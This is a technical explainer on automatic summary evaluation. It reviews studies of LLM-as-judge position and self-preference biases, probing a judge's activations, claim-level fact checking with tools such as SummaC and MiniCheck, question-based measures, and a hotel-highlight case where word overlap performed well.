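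Newer models still do this. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, collected 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published in 2025 and had four open-weight models summarise them. They held each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, because judges are sensitive to length. Four judges then compared every pair in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs for which the winner changed with the order, when the article came before the summaries in the prompt and when it came after them:

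| Judge | Article first | Article last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 33% |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of the pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. A researcher who tested only the article-first layout might conclude that the model favours whichever summary it reads first.

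Zarei and colleagues suspect that the order of the summaries decides the verdict when a judge sees little difference between them. Letting judges answer "equal" made verdicts less consistent in six of the eight settings when it was the only change, partly because judges often called a pair equal in one order and chose a winner in the other. When judges compared the summaries on four separate criteria, having them first write an analysis of each summary and allowing them to answer "equal" together cut inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%.

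The drawback was that the judges rarely chose a winner. They named the same summary in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called the pair equal both times in 51% to 67%. The study collected no human ratings, so the steadier verdicts may not be any closer to people's.

A judge can give different scores to an identical prompt on different runs. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* cites two earlier studies that observed this, by Stureborg and colleagues in 2024 and by Haldar and Hockenmaier in 2025. Zarei and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0, but the scores from their two reasoning judges still varied.

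Scores that average 20 sampled answers, like G-Eval's, vary less, but the variation still matters when two summaries have similar scores. In the bridge example, the 20 answers behind the score of 2.15 have a standard deviation of 0.65, so their average has a standard error of 0.65 / √20, or about 0.15. The other summary's standard error is 0.13. The difference between the two scores is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.20, so a fresh set of answers could quite easily reverse their order. Evaluators using open-weight models can avoid sampling by reading the probabilities of the five ratings directly.

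### Do judges favour text that models wrote?

Liu and colleagues based their warning on a dataset in which annotators had compared news summaries by freelance writers with GPT-3.5's. They grouped the pairs by whether the annotators preferred the writer's summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or found them equally good. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score in all three groups, including the one where the annotators preferred the writer's.

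The effect was small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4. The annotators barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so the sorting into groups is unreliable. Liu and colleagues offer this low agreement as one explanation for the effect. Their other explanation is that a model may apply the same criteria when it writes a summary as when it judges one. If so, training a model on a judge's scores would push it further towards summaries that the judge scores highly, whether or not readers prefer them.

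Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, found a stronger preference for machine summaries when they used nine small models, with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, as judges. The judges compared human references with machine summaries of about the same length for 562 articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum. A choice counted only if the judge made it again when the two summaries were shown in the opposite order. All nine judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge chose the machine summary more often when it shared fewer words with the human one. The pattern held even for summaries written by a model with a billion parameters.

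Part of that trend would appear even if the judges were unbiased. To get summaries that overlapped heavily with the references, Fang and colleagues had models rephrase the references while keeping their long phrases. Two versions of one text are hard to tell apart, so judges have little reason to prefer either consistently. The study also had no human ratings, and a preference for machine summaries over CNN/DailyMail references is not obviously wrong, since the experts in *SummEval* often shared it. But the preference is harder to justify when the summaries come from a model with a billion parameters, which is a weak summariser.

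A narrower claim is that a model favours its own text over other models' text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, then judge their own and each other's summaries. To see how much of each model's self-preference reflected quality, they also asked people to compare the models' summaries. People chose GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. The models, GPT-4 in particular, favoured their own summaries by more than these modest differences would justify. They preferred their own summaries most strongly over human-written ones, but the study did not ask people to make that comparison.

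Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they can recognise it. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of the other two models and of people 73.5% of the time. After GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were fine-tuned on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, their accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred it. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths or counting vowels, showed the same relationship. When the researchers put false author labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name on XSum, but the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail.

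In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most such measurements confuse self-preference with bad judging. Suppose GPT-4 chooses its own summary over a better one by another model. It might favour its own work, or it might be unable to tell which summary is better. To separate the two, they replaced GPT-4's summary with one by a third model that also lost to the same rival, and asked GPT-4 again. If GPT-4 chooses the replacement just as often, authorship cannot be the reason it chose its own summary.

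They applied this test to Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. The table shows the average probability that each judge gave to the losing summary. The last column follows from the differences in the paper:

| Judge and collection | Losing summary was its own | Losing summary was another model's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 47% | 69% |
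| GPT-4, XSum | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, XSum | 50% | 70% |

In this test, neither model favoured its own news summaries, and both rejected another model's inferior summary less than half the time. But the test may have overcorrected, because a replacement only had to lose to the same rival. It could still be better than the judge's own summary, which would explain why it got more votes. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that matching is harder for subjective tasks like this, and that they relied on a language model as their standard of quality. Over all 37,448 comparisons, which also covered mathematics, code and translation, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. Some remained on other tasks, mainly among larger models answering multiple-choice questions.

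Zarei and colleagues also found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model that both wrote and judged summaries in their study. For current models summarising news, misjudging summaries of similar quality seems a bigger problem than favouritism. Using a judge from a different developer than the summariser is still prudent, as it takes no extra effort.

### What a judge's activations contain

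*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, from November 2026, examines what happens inside the judge before it answers, as well as the answer itself. The tests described so far cover only the answer. The paper's two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, are open-weight models with about 27 billion parameters each. They scored all 1,600 *SummEval* summaries on the four qualities, using prompts in G-Eval's format.

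The researchers added a description of each rating to the prompts. For consistency, a 5 means the article supports every claim in the summary, a 3 means the summary has one clear error or unsupported claim, and a 1 means it has errors throughout. The prompts included the article for every quality except fluency, which depends on the summary alone. The score was G-Eval's weighted average of the ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number.

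The researchers compared these scores with the median of the three experts' ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha. The pattern on the 320 summaries they kept for testing was the same as on the full set. Alpha was negative for fluency, at −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, but between 0.48 and 0.64 for the other three qualities. On relevance, both judges agreed with the experts at least as well as one expert agreed with the other two.

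A low alpha could mean that the judge did not detect the quality, or that it detected the quality but its ratings reflected it poorly. To find out which, the researchers used the judges' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. Gemma has 5,376 numbers per layer there, and Qwen has 5,120. The main results use layer 53, which is near the output in both models.

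These lists are hard to interpret because one number can respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each list as a much longer one in which only a few entries are above zero. For Gemma, the longer list has 16,384 entries, of which about 45 are above zero for a given prompt. Each entry, called a feature, should ideally respond to one recognisable thing. In another model, for example, researchers found a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

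For each quality, the researchers kept the features that were active unusually often on summaries the experts rated 4 or 5, or on those they rated lower. This left 42 to 87 features per quality. When they shuffled the expert ratings at random and repeated the selection, only about 2 to 6 features passed on average, so most of the original features were not selected by chance. They then used the other 1,280 summaries to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the expert rating from these features.

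A probe has an advantage over the judge's own score, because it learns from the experts' ratings how generously the experts mark. As a control, the researchers trained a similar classifier on nothing but the probabilities that the judge gave to the five ratings. The table gives the alpha with the experts on the 320 test summaries:

| Quality | Gemma: own score | Gemma: retrained on its probabilities | Gemma: probe on features | Qwen: own score | Qwen: retrained on its probabilities | Qwen: probe on features |
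|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The probes beat the judges' scores in seven of the eight cases, though the gains on relevance are within the margin of error. In the eighth, consistency for Gemma, the model's own score was better than any probe's. A probe on the full list of activations did about as well as one on the selected features, with 0.58 for Gemma's fluency, so the autoencoder wasn't needed for the prediction.

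The researchers also used the features to check whether the judges distinguish the four qualities. They split the training summaries in half and selected features separately in each half. Selections for the same quality shared 86% of their features in Gemma and 83% in Qwen, compared with 62% and 40% for different qualities. But the judges grouped the qualities differently from the experts. The experts' consistency and fluency ratings tended to rise and fall together, while Gemma's moved in opposite directions.

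In most cases, more of the features marked bad summaries than good ones. For consistency, Gemma had 66 features that marked bad summaries and 21 that marked good ones. The researchers suggest two reasons. *SummEval*'s definitions mostly list faults to deduct points for, and bad summaries are so rare that a feature can stand out more easily by marking them. The imbalance therefore may not mean that a judge represents quality as an absence of faults. On coherence, where good and bad summaries are about equally common, the imbalance was small for Gemma and reversed for Qwen.

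It is unclear what the features stand for. Neuronpedia, a website with automatically generated descriptions of features, labels many of Gemma's as being about numbers or code. This may be because the researchers recorded the model just as it was about to write a number, or because the descriptions are based on general web text and miss what a feature does in this task.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers split the summaries at random, so the same articles and summarising systems appear in both the training and the test data. A probe could therefore learn to predict a system's usual rating from its style, without assessing the summary itself. The researchers found that the article explains almost none of the variation in the expert ratings, but the system explains up to 31%. A predictor that knew only the system could therefore reach a correlation of up to √0.31, or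 about 0.56, with the ratings.

The researchers give two reasons to doubt that their probes learned to recognise the systems. A probe that recognised systems should predict all four qualities about equally well, yet features selected for one quality predicted it better than the pooled features for all four. And a classifier that used 13 surface properties, such as length, punctuation and repeated phrases, reached an alpha of at most 0.14. Neither argument is decisive. The researchers trained a separate probe for each quality, so each probe could have learned the systems' averages for that quality, and a model's activations can capture style that 13 simple statistics miss. Testing the probes on systems kept out of the training data would settle the question.

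Even with a cleaner split, the probes would show only that the judge's activations contain the information, not that the judge uses it when it produces a rating. Probing also requires expert ratings and access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models like GPT-4 don't offer. The researchers recommend probes for diagnosing a judge, not for replacing its score.

### Why the fluency scores fail

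The negative alphas on fluency seem to come mainly from the two models' strictness, not from an inability to tell fluent writing from clumsy writing. A program that always answered 5 would have matched the experts' median rating on 86% of the summaries. Gemma matched it on 13% and Qwen on 25%, and when either model differed from the experts, it usually gave a lower score.

The judges did put the summaries in roughly the right order for fluency. Before rounding, their fluency scores had Kendall correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.38 to 0.44 for the other three qualities. Retraining on the judges' probabilities raised alpha from −0.42 to 0.38 for Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.39 for Qwen, closing most of the gap to the probes on the activations. This retraining can correct the scale but adds no information about the summaries. The remaining gap suggests that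 the activations hold some information about fluency that the scores lose, unless the probes were recognising which system wrote each summary.

The strictness probably comes from the text and the rubric. The machine summaries in *SummEval* are entirely in lower case and have stray spaces before punctuation, as in "his team 's 0-0 draw with burnley ." Under *SummEval*'s definition of fluency, raters look for formatting problems and capitalisation errors. The 2026 rubric is stricter, allowing a 5 only if there are no such problems and a 4 only if there is at most one minor issue. A judge that applied this literally could hardly give any of the summaries more than a 3. The experts used the same definition but evidently ignored the lower case, perhaps because every summary had it.

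The researchers suggest that the rubric may have contributed, but they did not test this by restoring the capitals or rewording the rubric. The explanation fits the results, because a fault that every summary shares lowers all the scores without changing their order. It would also explain how GPT-4's fluency scores for the same lower-case summaries could have a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the experts' scores in the G-Eval experiment, since a rank correlation is not affected by how strictly a rater scores.

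The crowd workers' median fluency ratings also disagreed with the experts' (alpha of −0.39), so people can fail in the same way. Their most common rating for every quality was 4, which suggests a general habit more than a strict reading of the definition.

A judge's strictness about formatting can distort even a ranking of systems. If one system writes in lower case and another doesn't, the judge's scores for the two will probably differ by more than an expert's would. A publisher with a pass mark of 4 would have accepted nearly all of the *SummEval* summaries using the experts' fluency ratings, but rejected many of them using Gemma's.

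Current summarisers rarely write ungrammatical sentences, so their summaries differ little in fluency. With the analysis step and the "equal" option, the judges in Zarei and colleagues' study gave inconsistent verdicts on fluency for only about 4% of the pairs, against 43% for informativeness, the quality closest to relevance. The fluency figure was low mostly because the judges called the summaries equally fluent in both orders. When nearly all summaries are fluent, a readability score depends heavily on how strictly the judge scores, so evaluators need to state in the rubric whether formatting counts and check the judge's scores against some human ratings.

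Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, compared measurable properties of summaries, such as word count and reading difficulty, with the relevance and coherence scores that people and GPT models gave. When they told the GPT models to use the properties that people's scores followed, the models' ratings moved closer to people's. They did not study fluency.

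## Checking a summary claim by claim

A judge that gives one overall rating has to fit every statement in a summary into a single number, and one false statement among several true ones is easy to miss. Here is a summary of the bridge story:

> The Harbour Road bridge will close to lorries from 1 June. Engineers found cracks in four of its supports. Cars may still cross, and repairs will cost £3 million.

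Everything is right except the number of cracked supports, which should be two. A judge might give this summary 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, but an editor couldn't tell from that rating what to correct.

The alternative is to split the summary into claims, check each one against the source document, and report the share that the source supports:

| Claim | Source document | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
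| The Harbour Road bridge will close to lorries from 1 June. | Closed to lorries from 1 June | Yes |
| Engineers found cracks in four of the bridge's supports. | Cracks in two supports | No |
| Cars may still cross the bridge. | Cars and buses may still cross | Yes |
| Repairs to the bridge will cost £3 million. | Repairs will cost £3 million | Yes |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75, and the table shows which claim is wrong. *FActScore* (2023) defines the same calculation for long texts by language models, such as biographies. It calls the claims atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each:

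score = atomic facts that the source supports / all atomic facts in the text

This is a kind of precision, so a summary consisting only of "Cars may still cross the bridge" would score 1. Measuring relevance requires a check in the other direction, from the source to the summary. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to look for errors in each sentence of the summary and to score the summary's completeness and conciseness.

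The claim score depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. The bridge summary scores 2/3 by sentence and 3/4 by claim. Separating the closure from its date, and the cracks from their number, raises the score to 5/6. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* against comparing claim scores that come from different ways of splitting. The calculation also treats all facts as equally important, an assumption stated in *OpenFActScore* (2025). A summary that got the lorry ban wrong and the number of supports right would also score 3/4.

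### Entailment between pairs of sentences

Splitting can also help entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, gave such a model a short document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support. Given both texts whole, the model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. They then ran it on every pair of a document sentence and a summary sentence:

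| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column and averages them, which gives 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985. In a longer summary, however, the average can hide an error. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89. The lowest sentence score is a better measure than the average for an evaluator who wants to reject every summary with an error.

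The other version has a small trained layer that uses all the values in a column, not just the highest. On six collections of human judgments, including SummEval and FRANK, it had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version and 69.4% for the best question-based measure. An entailment model that processed the whole texts got 61.3%.

Splitting doesn't account for all of that gain. With an entailment model trained only on Multi-NLI, the simpler version went from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. With the model Laban and colleagues finally chose, which had more varied training data, it got 72.1% on both, so the better model seems to have benefited less from splitting.

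Comparing sentences in pairs can also miss support that is spread over several source sentences. "The bridge will close to lorries because two of its supports have cracks" draws on two sentences of the bridge story, and neither entails it alone. Laban and colleagues compared summary sentences with blocks of two source sentences, which made almost no difference on their news summaries (74.7%).

### Asking questions of both texts

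Question-based measures such as FEQA can test a summary's faithfulness with questions drawn from the summary, or its relevance with questions drawn from the source. For example, the question "How many of the bridge's supports have cracks?" comes from the summary, and the two texts give different answers, "four" and "two". The question "Which vehicles may no longer cross?" comes from the source and tests whether the summary includes that information.

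*Evaluating Reference-Free Summarization Quality Metrics for Portuguese* (Ribeiro, Correia and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a direct judge. GPT-4.1 nano summarised Brazilian financial news articles in three sentences each. Four members of the research group rated 50 of the summaries from 1 to 5 for completeness and faithfulness, with two raters per summary. GPT-5 nano then wrote up to five questions about each article and each summary, and answered them from the other text. The researchers scored the answers in three ways. As a baseline, GPT-5 nano also gave each summary a direct score from 0 to 10.

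These are the Spearman correlations with the human completeness ratings:

| Method | Average of the two raters | Lower of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: does the summary give any answer? | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Questions: a model grades the answer | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Questions: word overlap between answers | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Direct score | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The best method was also the crudest, since it counted any answer, right or wrong. The direct judge barely distinguished good summaries from bad ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave the four summaries people rated lowest an average of 0.78 and the 18 they rated perfect an average of 0.72.

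With only 50 summaries, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.68, and the direct judge was a very small model. The compression rate (the article's length divided by the summary's) had a correlation of −0.42 with the average human rating, so word counts alone would have matched people about as well as the best set of questions did. This is plausible because three sentences can cover less of a long article. It is therefore unclear how much the questions added beyond length.

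The faithfulness ratings were not useful for comparing methods, because people gave full marks to 42 of the 50 summaries. Ribeiro and colleagues inspected the lowest-scoring cases and found errors that the raters had missed. One summary gave 2024 as a target date, although the article, from 2022, said "next year". The questions with model-graded answers caught this error. The researchers call the method "super-human", but a few hand-picked cases are weak evidence for that claim.

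### Small trained checkers and the price of splitting

Checking every claim with a large language model is expensive because it takes many calls. *MiniCheck* (2024) notes that the biographies in *FActScore* are 110 to 150 words long and contain 26 to 41 atomic facts each. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls per biography.

MiniCheck is a much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, trained to do the same job. GPT-4 generated 14,000 of its training examples, and the other 21,000 were difficult pairs from an existing entailment collection. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined. If the fact is that the bridge repairs will cost £3 million, the sentences might be "Repairing the supports will cost £2 million" and "The only other repair, to the deck, will cost £1 million". GPT-4 then wrote one document containing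 both sentences and another with one missing, which no longer supported the claim.

On ten collections of human-labelled claims, four of them from summaries, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 74.7% and GPT-4's was 75.3%. Running the whole test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. On the summaries, MiniCheck did better for CNN/DailyMail and interviews, and GPT-4 did better for XSum and meetings.

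A claim in this test was usually a full sentence, which may contain several statements. According to one summary sentence, airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence contains four statements, and one is false because the expert in the source agreed that airlines cannot control the weather.

Splitting such sentences mostly didn't help. Splitting them and rejecting any sentence with an unsupported fact raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled its cost to $212. MiniCheck's accuracy fell to 73.3%, and the accuracy of other trained checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points.

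One reason may be that errors accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful summary with ten claims has about a 40% chance of having at least one rejected. Splitting the summary into claims also introduces errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models sometimes left a multi-part claim whole and then accepted it on partial evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part came with its own evidence and reliable labels, but could otherwise be useless or harmful.

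Claims can also lose their context. On its own, "Engineers found cracks in four of its supports" doesn't name the bridge. The MiniCheck researchers had GPT-4 rewrite claims to stand alone, which changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the collection. GPT-4's accuracy as a checker stayed the same, and MiniCheck's fell by 0.6 points. A checker that is given the right document can often use it to resolve a pronoun. A program that must first search for the evidence doesn't have that document yet, and the researchers still recommend rewriting claims in that case.

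### Summaries by newer language models

Most of the summaries in the older tests came from systems that predate ChatGPT. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries that ten language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, wrote of 66 short passages. They chose passages for which popular detectors often disagreed about the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the unsupported words and labelled them "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". "Unwanted" errors contradict the passage or add something that is neither supported by it nor factual. "Benign" additions are missing from the passage but true or reasonable, such as a mention in a summary of the bridge story that lorries are heavier than cars. Readers may differ on "questionable" cases.

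Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for distinguishing clearly faithful summaries from clearly unwanted errors, but 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category and benign errors counted as faithful. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements, and in the first round alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Agreement can be higher on other material. Two researchers who labelled errors in summaries of novels for *LongNovel* (2026) had a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.82 on every type of error.

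The best detector on FaithBench, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and most of the others were close to 50%. These scores make the detectors look worse than they are, because Bao and colleagues picked the passages on which some of these same detectors disagreed. Choosing such difficult passages also inflated the summarizers' error rates, including the 39% of GPT-4o's summaries that had unwanted errors.

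Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran a broader comparison on FaithBench and three other collections, leaving out FaithBench's benign and questionable cases. They tested each detector on whole summaries and on claims that Llama 3.3 had extracted from them. The table gives balanced accuracy:

| Detector | Four collections, by claim | Four collections, whole summary | FaithBench, by claim | FaithBench, whole summary |
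|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (355 million parameters) | 65.2% | 58.3% | 62.8% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck (355 million) | 68.8% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 55.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 71.2% | 73.5% | 60.1% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 72.3% | 74.4% | 58.9% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 75.0% | 67.4% | 68.8% |

AlignScore and the two MiniCheck models are trained checkers, and the others are general language models. Splitting the summary into claims improved the results of the two smallest models by more than six points on average, but the larger ones did better with the whole summary. The general models used different prompts for the two tasks, so the wording may explain part of the difference in their results.

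Tamber and colleagues improved on all of these with FaithJudge, which gives a language model other summaries of the same article with their errors marked by people. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries, so the judge could use nine annotated ones when assessing the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. It missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. It also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition.

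FaithJudge needs human annotations for each article whose summaries it checks. That suits a leaderboard, where new models summarise the same articles, but not a newsroom that summarises a new article every few minutes.

### When the human label is wrong

A detector's accuracy also depends on the labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the *SummEval* summaries and 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries from the QAGS collection. Each model had to give a reason and quote the first unsupported words, or answer "none". For *SummEval*, a summary counted as faithful only if all three experts had given it 5 for consistency. GPT-5 Mini matched 89% of those labels and Gemini 87%, though calling every summary faithful would have matched 82%.

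Two of the researchers then re-examined 100 of the 242 *SummEval* summaries on which the expert label and the two models didn't all agree. In 34 cases, both models had reported an error in a summary that the experts had passed, and the researchers sided with the models every time. In another 29, both models had passed a summary that the experts had marked down, and the researchers sided with the models in 21. On the QAGS summaries, they sided with the models in 9 of the 10 cases where only the models had reported an error and in 6 of the 11 where only the human annotators had.

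The researchers could see the models' explanations while deciding, which may have swayed them. Having a third party judge from only the article and the summary would be a better test. Still, a quoted error is easy to verify, and 34 out of 34 is hard to explain by persuasion alone. Some apparent detector errors on *SummEval* are probably human errors.

### Political perspectives and chat summaries

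Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, built summaries whose scores they already knew, so they did not have to rate them. Their sources were sets of political articles arguing for one side. Annotators highlighted the key points of 50 documents, and a language model rewrote these as short statements. The researchers then assembled 370 summaries from correct points, reversed points and points from the opposing side. The scores were coverage, the share of the source's key points that a summary includes, and faithfulness, the share of the summary's points that are correct.

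The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with these known scores and how often it picked the better of two summaries of the same source. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each measure compares a summary with its source, not with a reference summary.

| Measure | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.47 / 78% | −0.04 / 39% |
| BERTScore recall | 0.53 / 82% | −0.03 / 42% |
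| ROUGE-L precision | −0.17 / 44% | 0.33 / 71% |
| BERTScore precision | 0.07 / 51% | 0.37 / 66% |
| SummaC | 0.03 / 49% | −0.02 / 32% |
| AlignScore | 0.26 / 50% | 0.65 / 77% |
| MiniCheck | 0.10 / 44% | 0.58 / 75% |
| FineSurE, faithfulness | 0.27 / 29% | 0.08 / 22% |
| Judge asked about coverage | 0.71 / 74% | 0.39 / 43% |
| Judge asked about faithfulness | 0.46 / 40% | 0.71 / 54% |

The judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral that rated summaries from 1 to 5, had the highest correlations. But BERTScore recall picked the summary with better coverage more often, and AlignScore and MiniCheck were better than the judge at picking the more faithful one. This is probably because of ties. A judge that gives both summaries a 4 hasn't picked either, and a measure that often ties can easily score below 50%, as FineSurE did. The judge's figures may also be slightly too high, because Ri and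 colleagues chose Mistral over other models for its results in this evaluation.

SummaC seems to have failed because of its method. The summaries put several points into one long sentence, and no single sentence in the articles is likely to entail all of them.

Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, tested whether combining measures works better than using one. They had a language model summarise chat conversations as a list of points, and people rated each point from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. Automatic measures matched each point with the closest one in a human-written reference summary. These are the correlations with the average human rating:

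| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge, point by point, yes or no weighted by confidence | 0.578 |
| Judge, point by point, rating on a scale | 0.465 |
| BERTScore | 0.221 |
| Judge, one rating for the whole summary | 0.164 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.148 |

With the same kind of rating, having the judge check summaries point by point raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.164 to 0.465. Malin and colleagues point out that people had also rated point by point, which favours a judge that works the same way. Matching a summary against a reference instead of the source is also a weakness.

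The combined measure used a model that learned from the human ratings how much weight to give each score, including scores for overlap between graphs of who did what. On held-out chat summaries, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.581, only 0.003 above that of the point-by-point judge alone, so the extra measures were hardly worth computing. Combining the scores helped much more on long answers to questions, where the correlation rose from 0.659 to 0.795.

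## Hotel descriptions: a case where word overlap did well

In most comparisons, language-model judges have followed human ratings more closely than word overlap has. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) reports an exception. It studies highlights, which are one-line summaries that a language model writes from a hotel's description, such as "Shop in the Mall of the Emirates thanks to the hotel's convenient location." Counting how many of a highlight's words occur in the description was about as good a predictor of people's complaints as any other measure tested, while three language-model judges did badly at marking errors. The result for overlap is convincing for this kind of text, but the result for the judges is less certain because they had a different and harder task.

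### Rating 120 highlights

The first test used 120 highlights by PaLM 2, a Google model. Thirty people compared each highlight with its description and reported no error, a hallucination, a contradiction, or both. Phrases like "a local gem" did not count as errors, since highlights are meant to be flattering. Schmidtová and colleagues dropped everyone who missed an obvious planted hallucination, which left 19 to 22 judgements per highlight. People often disagreed, and the researchers preserved this disagreement by using the share of people who reported an error. That share was higher for blatant errors than for subtle ones.

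Every measure compared the highlight with the description, not with a reference summary. These are the Spearman correlations with people's judgements, with the signs set so that a positive number means agreement:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | 0.58 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.56 |
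| BLEU, without the brevity penalty | 0.51 |
| Cosine of LaBSE sentence embeddings | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa v3) | 0.08 |

With 120 highlights, a correlation of 0.63 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.73, so the order of the top six scores is uncertain. The researchers tried 39 scores, which slightly inflates the results of the best ones. But the gap between the top six and the bottom two is too wide to be due to chance.

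ROUGE-L recall had a higher correlation than ROUGE-L precision (0.38), which is odd because recall against a source normally measures how much of the source a summary covers, and a one-line highlight covers almost none of it. The software probably had the two texts swapped, so that "recall" was the share of the highlight found in the description and "precision" was the share of the description that the highlight covered. The F1 results support this. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 is close to the smaller of the two. Its correlation here was 0.41, close to precision's, so precision was probably the smaller number.

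### Why overlap worked

Take an invented description:

> The Harbour Hotel in Marlow Bay is a short walk from the station. Most rooms have a balcony that faces the sea. Guests can play pool in the bar until midnight.

| Highlight | Accurate? | Words found in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Most rooms have a balcony that faces the sea. | Yes | 9 of 9 |
| Most rooms have a balcony and private sauna. | No, the sauna is invented | 5 of 8 |
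| Guests can play in the hotel pool until midnight. | No, the pool is a table game | 9 of 9 |
| Watch the waves from your own balcony. | Yes | 3 of 7 |

The invented sauna adds words that are not in the description, and a few such words lower the word-overlap score a lot in a one-line text. In a 100-word summary, the same three words would lower it by only three percentage points. The cosine similarity between whole-text embeddings barely changes, because every highlight is about the same hotel. The other sentence embeddings in the study did even worse than LaBSE, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.04, including one from a model trained to notice negation.

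Overlap fails on the last two rows. It gives the maximum score to the misleading pool highlight and the lowest score to a true highlight that uses different words from the description. A correlation of 0.63 therefore suggests that invented details were more common than recombined ones, and that most accurate highlights stayed close to the description's wording. ModernBERT's results are consistent with this. The share of people who reported an error had a correlation of 0.66 with the model's probability that a highlight was neutral (neither implied nor contradicted by the description), and 0.36 with its probability of contradiction.

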